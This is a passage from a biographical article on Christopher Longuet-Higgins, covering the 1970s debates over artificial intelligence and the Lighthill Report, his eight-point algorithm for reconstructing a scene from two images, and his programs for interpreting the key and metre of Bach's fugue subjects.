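Kenny also doubted that computers do arithmetic. He said they do it better than people only in the sense that clocks tell the time better than people. People use a clock to find out the time, but the clock does not know it. Longuet-Higgins did not answer this point, saying that he would be ashamed to spoil it.

He came closer to an answer in the tenth lecture, *Conclusions*, where he defined a decision as a turning point in a mental process. His example was an algorithm for filling a bucket with stones:

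1. Is the bucket full? If it is, stop.
2. If it is not, put in another stone and go back to step 1.

Waddington thought this a very low level of decision and asked why one could not simply tell the machine to carry on until a stone fell off. Longuet-Higgins replied that a computer can only carry out an "until" by repeatedly testing whether the condition holds. Kenny then compared the program to a leaf that the wind blows one way and then the other; if a computer decides only as a leaf does, it is a poor model of a mind.

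Longuet-Higgins conceded that a computer makes no decisions if it is described as hardware that changes from one state to the next, but he thought the same was true of a brain. He judged a description by whether it helps us to understand the system. Talk of decisions helps with a program that contains tests but adds nothing to our understanding of a leaf. This is a fair reply to Kenny's comparison, but it gives "decision" a much weaker meaning than it ordinarily has. Lucas pointed out that people can give reasons for their decisions. Longuet-Higgins agreed, and added that the bucket program had no intentions.

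Kenny reminded Longuet-Higgins of a better example, a program that he and Stephen Isard were writing to play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) and explain its moves. If its opponent asked why it had made a move, it might answer "Because if I had not you could have won". Longuet-Higgins and Isard wanted the program to construct such answers from the meanings of the words and the rules of English syntax. Longuet-Higgins called its reasons "rather primitive" and admitted that the programmer set its higher goals, such as winning.

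Lucas had a more general objection to algorithms as an account of mind. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. In *The Autonomy of Mind*, Lucas argued that one can number all of a computer's procedures and all the questions one might put to it, and then construct a question it cannot answer correctly. Because a person can see the answer, he concluded, a person must be more than an algorithm.

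Longuet-Higgins wrote a question on a blackboard about whether a rational being would fail to answer yes to that same question. Anyone who answers yes is saying that a rational being would not answer yes. Lucas asked what the question was, and Longuet-Higgins told the audience that Lucas had failed to give an affirmative answer. Lucas protested that the question refers to itself and so is never complete, a fault that his own numbering avoids. Longuet-Higgins's second, more serious reply was that one must know that a system's axioms are consistent to see that its unprovable Gödel statement is true, and that people do not always know this. At the time, for example, nobody could say whether the axioms of arithmetic would remain consistent if Fermat's last theorem were added. Lucas answered that one may properly assume that elementary arithmetic is consistent, but this leaves open how a person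 would know whether an arbitrary system is.

The four men gave a second series the following year. In its final session, *Questions and Answers*, Longuet-Higgins said he could form no coherent idea of reason except as something algorithmic. Waddington asked how he would recognise a conscious computer. Longuet-Higgins suggested measuring consciousness by the rate at which a being reorganises its internal model of the world, and said one would have to study the program to find out. He did not think it very important philosophically that a human had written the program. Waddington pointed out that one could easily write a program that revised its model continually, even at random. Longuet-Higgins admitted he was not entirely happy with his definition.

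### The commission and the three categories

During these lectures, Longuet-Higgins's school friend James Lighthill, now a professor of applied mathematics at Cambridge, was reviewing artificial intelligence for the Science Research Council (SRC). The council was receiving more and more grant applications in the field, and Edinburgh wanted it to pay for an expensive American computer, the PDP-10. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked for an outsider's view.

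Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, used Lighthill's papers to show that the council gave him a preliminary steer. Michie (1990), in *Lighthill 17 years on*, complained that Flowers had commissioned Lighthill's review privately, although the council's own computing committee had produced a policy review that favoured more support for machine intelligence. Lighthill described his work as two months of reading and discussion, and Agar found that he charged for 39 days at £12.60 a day. His list of about fifty sources includes Longuet-Higgins and three members of Longuet-Higgins's group, Isard, Buneman and Willshaw. It also includes leading Americans whose work Lighthill had read but whose opinions, according to Michie, he had not asked for.

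Lighthill finished in July 1972. The council published his survey in April 1973 together with four replies, and all five texts are in Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), *Lighthill Report*. He divided the field into three categories:

| Category | Examples | Lighthill's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A: advanced automation | Reading printed characters, machine translation, proving theorems | Clear aims, some success, many disappointments |
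| B: bridge activity, or building robots | Robots with eyes and hands, chess programs | Failed to connect A and C |
| C: computer-based study of the central nervous system | Models of the cerebellum, of vision, of memory and of language | Clear aims, some success, best when close to the data |

Lighthill blamed much of the disappointment on the combinatorial explosion. If a program has 30 choices at each step, it faces 810,000 possible paths after four steps and more than 650 billion after eight. He concluded that programs coped with this only when programmers built in a great deal of human knowledge about a narrow problem. He expected the field to split during the next 25 years, with A joining engineering and C joining psychology and neurobiology. Agar finds this ironic because Michie, in an earlier report to the council, had drawn the field as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, brain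 research at the other and a bridge between them marked with a question mark. Agar thinks that Lighthill must have taken his map from Michie's, directly or indirectly.

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, rejected Lighthill's account of category B. He took the "B" to stand for basic research, which looks for possible mechanisms of intelligent behaviour, whether or not they are economical or used by any animal. He argued that most of the field's new ideas had come from this work. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, largely agreed with Lighthill and thought "artificial intelligence" a pernicious label for a very mixed bunch of activities.

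### Longuet-Higgins's comment

Longuet-Higgins began by praising Lighthill for asking whether the aims of each piece of work were technological or scientific. If they were technological, he wrote, one should ask exactly what the project was meant to achieve, what resources it needed and how likely it was to succeed, as with any other development work in automation. He accepted Lighthill's criticism of the field's technological record and shared his doubts about robotics as a technology.

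Longuet-Higgins was harder on the council's own computing review, which had grouped several subjects under machine intelligence because none of them seemed to require the study of human thought or perception. He remarked that analytical chemistry could qualify by that standard too. Michie, in his own reply, cited the same review as support for giving the field special encouragement.

Longuet-Higgins stated one scientific disagreement with Lighthill. Lighthill's name for category C, and some of his remarks about it, suggested to him that Lighthill cared more about the brain's hardware than its software. Longuet-Higgins agreed that anyone who models networks in the brain should respect its anatomy, as an engineer would open up a computer before speculating about its circuits. But he argued, as he had in his Gifford Lectures, that understanding a computing system also requires studying its programs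 and languages, and that the corresponding questions about people belong to psychology. He added that the most impressive achievement of artificial intelligence so far was a working model of how people understand language, presumably meaning Winograd's program.

Psychologists needed to explain how people represent and use their knowledge, and Longuet-Higgins thought that only programs, not prose, could express theories complicated enough to do this. Running such a theory on a computer also reveals its defects immediately.

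Which sciences, then, would gain from artificial intelligence? He named four groups of "cognitive sciences":

- mathematical, including logic and the theory of programs
- linguistic, from meaning and grammar to the sounds of speech
- psychological, including the study of vision, hearing and touch
- physiological, including the study of the senses and the organs of the brain

Longuet-Higgins suggested that the singular "cognitive science" might be better than "cognitive sciences", since none of these sciences could in the end be studied alone. He proposed it as the name of a joint subject two years before Daniel Bobrow and Allan Collins used it in the subtitle of a book and four years before the journal *Cognitive Science* began. Bushell credits him with coining the term, but it is safer to credit him with an early and influential proposal, because he did not present the words as new and similar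 ones were already in use. Harvard, for example, had opened a Center for Cognitive Studies in 1960.

Longuet-Higgins ended with the dispute over category B. He held "no particular brief" for bridging activities, but he sympathised with Sutherland's idea of basic artificial intelligence, because some problems recur throughout cognitive science. He gave the examples of a mathematician discovering a theorem, a listener following one voice at a cocktail party and a nephew managing to read his aunt's handwriting, all of whom seem to bring a wide range of knowledge together instantly.

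Longuet-Higgins agreed with Lighthill on technology, robots and the purpose of the field, and Bushell writes that he was "firmly on Lighthill's side". But he leaned towards Sutherland on the condemnation of category B, which Sutherland had called the crux of the report, even though he had announced only one disagreement. His comment was also only partly a defence of artificial intelligence. He defended programs as theories of the mind, but said nothing in support of Edinburgh's robots or the American computer that Michie wanted. Even his examples of general problems were all things that people do, whereas Sutherland's basic research could include mechanisms found in no living creature.

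### Michie and McCarthy on the purpose of the field

Michie wanted a general theory of intelligent systems that would cover both machines and brains, just as aerodynamics applies to both aircraft and birds. He defended chess programs and robots as experiments towards this theory. In his reply he compared robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test ideas about aerodynamics.

John McCarthy of Stanford, one of the founders of the field, went further. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, he complained that Lighthill's categories left no room for the main scientific task, the study of information and problem solving independently of both applications and living things. He argued that the method depends more on the problem than on the solver. Chess seems to require looking ahead, whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. For McCarthy, a chess program could therefore be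 good science even if people learned nothing from it about human players, whereas for Longuet-Higgins that would have removed the main reason for writing it. McCarthy also criticized AI researchers, complaining that too many got a computer to do something new and then published the fact without explaining how the program worked.

McCarthy and Michie also debated Lighthill at the Royal Institution in London in 1973 for a BBC broadcast. McCarthy (1990) recalled pointing out that physicists had studied turbulence for a century without fully understanding it. Lighthill, an expert on fluids, replied that it was time to give up on turbulence. To McCarthy's regret, the BBC left the exchange out.

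In Britain the report damaged confidence in the field for almost a decade. According to Michie, the council ended funding for Edinburgh's robot project in February 1973, before the report was published, and many researchers then found jobs abroad.

### The resignation of 1974

In 1974 Longuet-Higgins wrote to the university that he intended to resign and move to Sussex. Bushell thinks that his failure to defend the department cannot have helped his relations with Michie and "probably hastened" the move. This inference is reasonable but rests mainly on the order of events. The quarrels over administration and computers were older than the report, and his group had been a separate unit since 1971, though the report may have made an existing breach worse. According to Agar, Lighthill later asserted that difficulties at Edinburgh had driven out both Gregory and Longuet-Higgins. Gregory left in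 1970, before Lighthill was commissioned to write the report, so it cannot have caused his departure. By 1990 Michie had praised Longuet-Higgins's unit in print for laying "foundations of the highest quality" for cognitive science at Edinburgh and Sussex.

### Remarks on danger, and a prediction

Longuet-Higgins said little in public about the dangers of computers. In his first Gifford lecture he observed that many people saw the computer as a threat, and attributed this to its ability to carry out logical operations, which no earlier machine could do. He then discussed what it could teach psychologists. He was sharper in the last sentence of his 1973 comment, where he feared that if advanced automation developed without regard to cognitive science, the spin-off would "inflict multiple injuries on human society". He did not say what the injuries would be or how cognitive science would prevent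 them.

He returned to the subject in *Mental Processes* (1988), an essay for the London Review of Books on Philip Johnson-Laird's *The Computer and the Mind*. He wrote that the computer had become a threat to economic stability, the balance of terror and even human dignity. He asked whether an "Ultra-Intelligent Machine" indifferent to human fate was about to displace us, or whether this was a Frankenstein fantasy that clear thinking could cure. He turned to the book without answering, and the question reads as a reviewer's opening rather than a forecast. The rest of the essay repeats his older theme that anyone who thinks a theory of language is watertight should try programming it.

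In his 1973 comment, Longuet-Higgins predicted that "for some time to come" the most valuable work in artificial intelligence would express abstract theories of our mental faculties as programs, and that mathematical models of the brain would matter less. This was a defensible forecast in the 1970s, but the generative tools whose explosive growth Bushell noted in December 2025 run on neural networks, which learn from examples much of the knowledge that Longuet-Higgins expected theorists to write out. The networks' success does not vindicate mathematical brain modelling, because they are not faithful models of the brain.

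## Sussex: computer vision, music and honours, 1974–2004

Longuet-Higgins took his Royal Society professorship to Sussex, where he joined the experimental psychologists in the School of Biological Sciences. From 1984 to 1986 he also directed the Institute of Cognitive and Information Sciences, which the Royal Society credits him with founding. According to the University of Edinburgh obituary, the institute was meant to bring together scattered groups in computer engineering, computer science, linguistics and experimental psychology. His 1973 list of the cognitive sciences was similar, but included physiology instead of engineering. He retired in 1988.

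In 1987 MIT Press published his collected papers as *Mental Processes: Studies in Cognitive Science*. It includes his work on two problems that occupied him at Sussex: how a viewer can recover the shape of a scene from flat images, and how a listener makes sense of a tune.

### A scene from two pictures

People judge depth partly from the difference between their two eyes' views and partly from how the view changes as they move. In 1980 Longuet-Higgins and K. Prazdny analysed the second case, the flow of images across a moving observer's retina. When a near point and a far point lie in the same direction, turning the eye shifts their images equally, but moving the eye to a new position shifts the near point's image more. The difference between the two shifts therefore depends only on the eye's change of position, and an observer can use it to work out the direction of movement.

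The following year, in *A computer algorithm for reconstructing a scene from two projections*, Longuet-Higgins (1981) considered two separate views of a scene and assumed that the viewer does not know how the two viewpoints are related. Surveyors who work from photographs face this problem, and he argued that people do too, because the brain's non-visual information about where each eye is pointing is much less accurate than the images on the retinas. He also assumed it was known which points in the two pictures showed the same point in the scene, although finding these matches is a hard problem in itself.

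Suppose a camera takes two pictures of a stationary scene, moving between them. If image positions are measured from the centre of the picture in units of the camera's focal length, a point at distance *Z* straight ahead, *X* to the side and *Y* up appears at *x* = *X*/*Z* and *y* = *Y*/*Z*. The vectors **p** = (*x*, *y*, 1) for the first picture and **p′** = (*x′*, *y′*, 1) for the second give the directions of the lines of sight to the point.

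The object and the two camera positions form a triangle, so both lines of sight lie in one plane with the line that joins the cameras. If *R* is the camera's rotation and **t** its movement, this condition becomes

$$\mathbf{p}'^{\mathsf T}E\,\mathbf{p}=0,\qquad E=R\,[\mathbf t]_\times$$

where [**t**]ₓ is the matrix that forms the vector product of **t** with whatever it multiplies. Computer scientists call *E* the essential matrix. It has three rows and three columns, and multiplying out the condition gives

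$$x'x\,e_{11}+x'y\,e_{12}+x'e_{13}+y'x\,e_{21}+y'y\,e_{22}+y'e_{23}+x\,e_{31}+y\,e_{32}+e_{33}=0$$

The pictures supply *x*, *y*, *x′* and *y′*, so this is a linear equation in the nine unknown entries of *E*. Doubling all nine entries leaves the equation true, so only their ratios matter, and the eight-point algorithm finds these ratios from eight matched pairs.

The direction of movement follows from *E*, because **t** is the one direction that *E* turns into zero. But *E* does not determine the sign of **t**, and two different rotations fit the same *E*, so there are four possible arrangements of the cameras. The objects lie in front of both cameras in only one of them. Once the arrangement is known, each object's position is the point where the two lines of sight to it meet.

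A simple example is a camera that slides one step to the right without turning. The equation reduces to *y* = *y′*, so every object stays at the same height in the picture. Its sideways shift is *x* − *x′* = 1/*Z*, with *Z* measured in steps. An object that shifts by 0.25 is four steps away, and one that shifts by 0.1 is ten. The pictures do not show how long a step is. A model at one-hundredth scale, photographed with a step of 1 centimetre, gives the same two pictures as the full-sized scene with a step of 1 metre.

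Surveyors had used a similar matrix long before 1981, but Longuet-Higgins introduced it to computer vision. His method uses eight pairs of points, more than the minimum. A rotation has three unknown angles and a direction has two, so five pairs should be enough, and David Nistér published an efficient five-point method in 2004. With eight pairs, the equations are linear and therefore much easier to solve.

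### Where the method breaks down

The algorithm fails for some arrangements of points even when every measurement is perfect. Faugeras (2004), in *In Memory of Hugh Christopher Longuet-Higgins*, lists a chapter on them from *Mental Processes*, "Configurations that Defeat the Eight-Point Algorithm". The eight equations fail to determine *E* whenever a quadric surface, such as a sphere, a cone or a pair of planes, passes through all eight points and both camera positions. Nine points normally determine a quadric, so ten random positions will not all lie on one. But the eight corners of a cube impose only seven conditions, because every quadric through seven of the corners also passes through the eighth. The two camera positions bring the total to nine, so a suitable quadric always exists and the method fails wherever the cameras are.

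A more common complaint was that noise, even an error of a pixel or so in the matched points, could ruin the result. According to Richard Hartley's *In Defense of the Eight-Point Algorithm* (1997), the prevailing view by the 1990s was that the method was "virtually useless for most purposes". Hartley was concerned with uncalibrated cameras, whose focal length is unknown. The same linear equation holds for them, with a more general matrix in place of *E*, but the coordinates are in pixels. If *x* and *y* are around 1,000, the multipliers in the equation range from 1 to about a million, and small errors in the data can cause large errors in the solution.

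Hartley's remedy was to shift the origin in each picture to the centre of the matched points, rescale the coordinates so that the points lay at an average distance of √2 from it, run the algorithm, and convert the answer back. In his experiments on real images, this made the results comparable with those of the best iterative methods, which are much more complicated. The problem therefore came mostly from the choice of coordinates. Rescaling does not help with the special arrangements, where the algorithm fails for geometrical reasons.

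Current systems can learn much of the process from examples. D4RT, a neural network that won the best-paper award at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, estimates depth, matching points and camera parameters together from video, even when objects in the scene are moving. It includes the matching step that Longuet-Higgins left aside, but correct estimates for a motionless scene must still satisfy his equation.

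Longuet-Higgins continued to work on the subject after he retired. *A method of obtaining the relative positions of 4 points from 3 perspective projections* (Longuet-Higgins, 1991) reduced the number of points needed by adding a third view. Shimon Ullman had proved that three views of four points determine their arrangement, apart from a mirror image, if the viewer is so far away that perspective can be ignored. Longuet-Higgins extended this to a closer approximation to perspective and used the extended result to construct a method for full perspective. The method tolerated measurement errors reasonably well unless the four points were nearly in one plane or the views were nearly the same.

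### Octaves, fifths and thirds

Longuet-Higgins began publishing on music in 1962, while still a professor of chemistry. His first two papers on the subject, "Letter to a Musical Friend" and its sequel, set out a theory of harmony based on three intervals. An octave doubles the frequency of a note, a perfect fifth multiplies it by 3/2, and a major third multiplies it by 5/4. He argued that every interval in Western tonal harmony is a combination of these three, so its frequency ratio has the form 2ˣ3ʸ5ᶻ, where x, y and z are integers.

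In *The Well-tempered Computer*, Mark Steedman calls this the first complete formal account of harmonic relations, while acknowledging earlier partial proposals by Arnold Schoenberg, Paul Hindemith and others. Steedman was a student and collaborator of Longuet-Higgins, so he was not a neutral judge.

Since notes an octave apart have much the same harmonic function, one can ignore octaves and draw the notes on a flat grid. Each step to the right is a fifth up and each step towards the top is a major third up:

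| Major thirds from C's row | One fifth down | C's column | One fifth up | Two fifths up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two up | C♯ | G♯ | D♯ | A♯ |
| One up | A | E | B | F♯ |
| None | F | C | G | D |
| One down | D♭ | A♭ | E♭ | B♭ |

The seven notes of C major form a compact block in the two middle rows: F, C, G and D, with A, E and B above the first three. G♯ and A♭ are on opposite sides of the block. G♯ is two major thirds above C, so its frequency is 5/4 × 5/4 = 25/16, or 1.5625, times that of C. A♭ is a major third below the C an octave up, so its frequency is 2 ÷ 5/4 = 8/5, or 1.6, times that of the lower C. A♭ is therefore higher than G♯ by about two fifths of a semitone.

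A piano has only one key for both G♯ and A♭. Its tuning divides the octave into twelve equal semitones, so the note eight semitones above C has a frequency ratio to C of 1.587, which matches neither G♯ (1.5625) nor A♭ (1.6). A computer that receives only the number of the piano key must therefore work out from the other notes which one the composer meant. The note is G♯ if the tune is in A minor, where it is the semitone below the keynote, and A♭ if the tune is in C minor.

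The notes sounding at the time are sometimes not enough to identify a note. In a chord of C, E and a third note that could be G♯ or A♭, the steps between every pair of notes on the grid add up to the same total either way. Steedman points out that the chord stays ambiguous until the next chord. If that is F major, listeners hear the third note as G♯, which rises a semitone to A.

### From the keyboard to the page

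In 1971 Longuet-Higgins and Steedman's *On Interpreting Bach* turned the theory into two programs, using the 48 fugue subjects of Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*, the short unaccompanied tunes that open the fugues. One program worked out the key and spelled the notes from their keyboard positions alone. The other worked out the metre from the lengths of the notes. Both modelled the listener, and neither learned any rules. Longuet-Higgins and Steedman thought it would be "a monstrous impertinence" to try to write a grammar that could generate such tunes.

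The first program starts with all 24 major and minor keys. The first note of the subject belongs to 14 of them, so the program eliminates the other ten, and it does the same with each new note. The fugue in C♯ minor from Book I has a four-note subject. After three notes, only F minor and C♯ minor are left, and the fourth rules out F minor. The program can then spell the second note, which is C on the keyboard, as B♯, as Bach did. If a note would eliminate every remaining key, the program chooses one whose keynote is the first note of the subject or, failing that, one whose fifth is the first note. It applies the same rule if more than one key remains at the end.

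Once it has the key, the program uses two more rules for accidentals (notes outside the key). One is based on how Bach wrote runs of semitones, and the other chooses the position on the grid closest to the notes already heard. The program found the right key for all 48 fugues and spelled every accidental as Bach did.

The result is impressive, but the program needed the preference rule at the end of 17 subjects, and the rule suited the material because fugue subjects nearly always begin on the keynote or the fifth above it. Steedman dropped the rule in his later work for this reason. He also showed that closeness on the grid cannot replace knowledge of keys. For example, one of Bach's A minor fugues opens with E, C, F and G♯. The closest grouping of these four notes turns the G♯ into an A♭ and suggests F minor, a mistake listeners would not make.

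To find the beat, the second program takes the length of the first note as its unit and then looks for reasons to enlarge it. It never goes back to a shorter unit, or to one that cuts across the unit it has. A long note that starts on a beat can double or treble the unit. So can a "dactyl", a note followed by two equal shorter ones and then a longer one. In the C minor fugue from Book I, the steps are as follows:

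1. The first note is a semiquaver (a sixteenth note), which becomes the unit.
2. The third note is twice as long, so the unit becomes a quaver.
3. The fifth, sixth and seventh notes form a dactyl two quavers long, so the unit becomes a crotchet.
4. Another dactyl begins two crotchets after the first, with an unaccented crotchet between them and another after it. The program groups the crotchets in pairs, which gives Bach's half-bar.

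Later in the subject a crotchet starts off the beat. The program has already fixed a metrical unit, so it treats the note as a syncopation, whereas a program that only followed long notes would move the beat to fit the note.

The metre program was less successful than the key program. It usually stopped before finding the whole bar, it could not find the metre of tunes whose notes were all the same length, and it made mistakes in six of the 48 subjects. Longuet-Higgins and Steedman thought that a musician would probably make the same mistake in three of the six, where Bach departs from the beat before he has made it clear.

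These programs took note lengths from the score, but in a real performance no two crotchets last exactly the same time. In *Perception of melodies*, Longuet-Higgins (1976) therefore described a program that worked from real keyboard performances. It used the length of the last beat to predict when the next would fall. If a note began close enough to that moment, the program counted it as on the beat and adjusted the beat length to follow the player's tempo. It then divided each beat into two or three parts, and divided these again where necessary, until every note began at a division.

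The test melody was the cor anglais solo from Act III of Wagner's *Tristan und Isolde*, which is difficult because its rhythm is irregular and its harmony shifts. The program's version largely agreed with Wagner's notation. One solo is a much smaller sample than 48 fugue subjects, but it tested the theory on a human performance and on music written more than a century after Bach's first book of fugues.

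In a 1979 lecture, Longuet-Higgins explained the problem with an imaginary visit to a music shop. A customer unrolls a few feet of an old pianola roll and cannot tell from the holes how many beats there are in a bar, or whether the piece starts on the keynote. He takes it home, plays it, and recognises "Colonel Bogey" within seconds. The holes contain all the notes, so the customer must be supplying the structure himself as he listens.

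In his last active years he worked on the reverse problem, how to turn a score into a performance with musically satisfying phrasing. He and Steedman had noted in 1971 that players slightly alter the lengths of notes to help listeners follow the metre, and that deciding how to do so was an aesthetic question of great delicacy. He never published his later work on phrasing. According to the University of Edinburgh obituary, someone would have to reconstruct it from his carefully kept notebooks.

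### Honours and the Longuet-Higgins Prize

Most of his later honours recognised his work as a whole or his chemistry. The US National Academy of Sciences made him a foreign associate in 1968, the Royal Society of Edinburgh elected him a fellow in 1969, and the London Mathematical Society awarded him its Naylor Prize in 1981. He was a governor of the BBC from 1979 to 1984. York, Essex, Bristol, Sussex and Sheffield gave him honorary doctorates. Sheffield's, in the 1990s, was in music, which he had considered as a profession while at Oxford.

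Computer vision researchers named a prize after him in 2005, the year after his death. The IEEE Computer Society's *Longuet-Higgins Prize* goes each year to papers from the CVPR conference of ten years earlier that have significantly influenced the field. The latest award went to two papers from 2016 (IEEE Computer Society, 2026). Both describe neural networks, the approach that Longuet-Higgins had urged Hinton to give up. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, by Kaiming He and colleagues, introduced shortcut connections that let researchers train much deeper networks. *You Only Look Once*, by Joseph Redmon and colleagues, presented a network that finds and labels the objects in an image in a single pass, fast enough for live video.
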